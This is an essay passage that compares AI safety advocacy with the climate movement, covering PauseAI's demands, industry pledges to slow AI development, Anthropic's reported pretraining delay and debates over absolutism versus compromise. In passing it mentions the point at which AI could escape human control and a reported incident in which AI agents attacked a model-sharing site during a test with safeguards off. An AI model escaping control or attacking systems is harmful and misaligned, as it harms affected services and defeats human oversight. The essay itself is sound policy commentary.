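Opponents of a pause have stated conditions too. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson says that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough for him to support a pause, and asks readers what would change their minds. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince the company, so his condition is as hard to check as PauseAI's.

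### Fewer polluters and larger promises

Billions of people add to climate change, while only a few companies build the most powerful AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that this could make AI the easier problem. The same difference could also make an absolute position easier for AI safety advocates to hold. Almost every climate activist heats a home or takes a bus, so she has to decide what level of emissions to accept. Hardly anyone trains advanced AI models, so an advocate can obey a rule against doing so without changing her life.

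The same essay remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates their benefits, which include heat, transport and fertiliser. But climate campaigners can often offer another way to get the same benefit, such as an electric bus in place of a diesel one. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that clean technologies are now often the cheaper option, and doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. AI risk advocates may therefore have to ask people to wait for benefits that nothing else can provide yet.

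Tetlock's research suggests that advocates' reaction to AI's promised benefits will depend on what those benefits are. For anyone who holds human survival sacred, weighing the risk of extinction against a company's profits is a taboo trade-off. Weighing it against the lives of cancer patients is a tragic trade-off, which people are more willing to consider. Promised medical benefits should therefore make absolutism less likely among advocates who believe the promises, while those who don't will see only the profits.

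### Uncertainty and short deadlines

Scientists can measure global warming directly, and an international panel reviews the evidence for governments. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) contrasts this panel and the Paris Agreement with the response to AI, a risk he thinks the world barely takes seriously. AI researchers have no agreed estimate that Priya and Martin could use to judge whether 10% or 0.01% is closer to the truth.

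The lack of consensus among experts on AI risk makes absolutism harder to detect, because an advocate who refuses to change position may simply estimate the risk differently. It is less clear whether it also makes absolutism more common. An advocate with a fixed opinion can usually find an expert who shares it, and new evidence will seldom force her to reconsider, but she also has less reason to treat everyone who disagrees as a denier.

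The nature of the worst case probably has a stronger effect. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C came to look like a cliff edge, although the science described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that the fight was not over and that every fraction of a degree mattered. The essay describes a similar risk in arguments about the exact moment when AI will become as capable as people.

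More capable AI may make harms such as spam or job losses gradually worse. But *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, and says nobody knows where that point is. If crossing it would be irreversible, even someone who weighs risks against benefits may want a strict limit well before it. AI safety advocates therefore have more reason to speak in absolute terms than climate campaigners have when discussing a tenth of a degree of warming, so such language is weaker evidence that they hold an absolute value.

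AI may also change much faster than the climate. Most AI risk advocates have had less time to become attached to a particular policy than the environmentalists who spent decades opposing nuclear power. But a short deadline probably also makes people less patient with compromise. A climate campaigner can accept a weak law and hope to strengthen it later, while someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may see a weak law as wasting the last chance to act.

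### Advocates inside the industry

For much of the climate movement's history, few people in the fossil-fuel industry acknowledged the problem. In July 2026, by contrast, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

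On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to his later summary, it called for independent evaluators with access similar to employees', for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

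Anthropic went further in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

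UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it.

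A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the report, explains that companies would have to show adequate protection before moving to the next level. OpenAI also said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control, but it did not say what should happen to a company that broke the limit.

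These promises are much easier to make than to check. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company had already told investors about a delay in October, before selling shares to the public in November, and it released new products in September and November. The essay still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors could have legal consequences.

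Even if Anthropic keeps every promise, the effect may be small. Lifland reports that in the project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that AI needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. UA.News also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks this accusation is weak because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the argument about AI is public.

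Absolutism should be less common among advocates who work inside the AI industry. Someone who believes that nobody should ever build superintelligence is unlikely to join a company that is trying to build it. Those who do join have usually decided that some risk is worth accepting, and they regularly make trade-offs when they argue over release dates or computing power. But we can't infer much from this about advocates outside the companies. If most people who are willing to compromise go to work at the companies, protest groups may become more absolutist, just as a movement becomes more confident when its doubters leave.

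Insiders at AI companies can also have firm commitments, since their salaries and shares give them a reason to conclude that careful development is possible. Psychologists who study only protesters would miss these commitments.

### The case for firm commitment

Many campaigners would say that a movement achieves nothing without firm commitment, which the comparison has so far treated mainly as something that might stop people from learning. A company can more easily wait for a moderate critic to lose interest than outlast someone who will come back every day for ten years.

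PauseAI argues that a movement must be ready before a political opportunity appears, because nobody can build one in the few weeks the opportunity lasts. *Notes from the other existential risk* makes a similar case using the philosopher Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change requires a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the existing system, as well as a crisis.

The essay applies this to the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People were shocked, then others explained that the attack happened in a test with the safeguards switched off, and news coverage turned to other topics. According to the essay, AI safety has plenty of ideas but lacks a broad movement to keep up the pressure.

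One precedent Transformer describes is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said that direct action had failed to achieve its goals. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. This is one case, and the moderates may have succeeded partly for other reasons, such as rising energy bills.

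Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, looks to the campaign against the slave trade as a model. Its supporters formed a committee in 1787 and won a ban on the trade twenty years later, while full abolition took about three more decades. They were firm about what they wanted to end, but they worked with members of Parliament as well as the public, and they attacked the trade before slavery itself. Parliament eventually paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, which many opponents of slavery must have found hard to accept. Evidently, a movement can hold a value as absolute and still achieve its goal through a compromise that conflicts with that value.

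However, people look for lessons in the campaigns they admire, so the successful movements they study are a biased sample. The German anti-nuclear movement was also patient, committed and effective, but if the estimates of deaths from air pollution are roughly right, it did considerable harm by getting working reactors closed. Commitment can help a movement achieve its aims even when those aims are harmful.

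Advocates could be firm about their goal and flexible about how to reach it. PauseAI describes its ultimate goal as preventing catastrophe, and a pause as what it demands to achieve that goal. A member who accepts this distinction could support a different policy that worked better without giving anyone reason to call her a traitor.

One drawback of flexibility in negotiations is that once a movement says what would satisfy it, companies have a reason to claim they have already done it. A group that says "never" avoids this problem. The Future of Life Institute's conditions offer some protection, because they leave the judgement to scientists in general and to the public. If the institute's supporters also agreed beforehand how to measure scientific consensus, for example with an anonymous survey of researchers who have no financial stake in the result, both they and the companies would find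 it harder to change the standard later.
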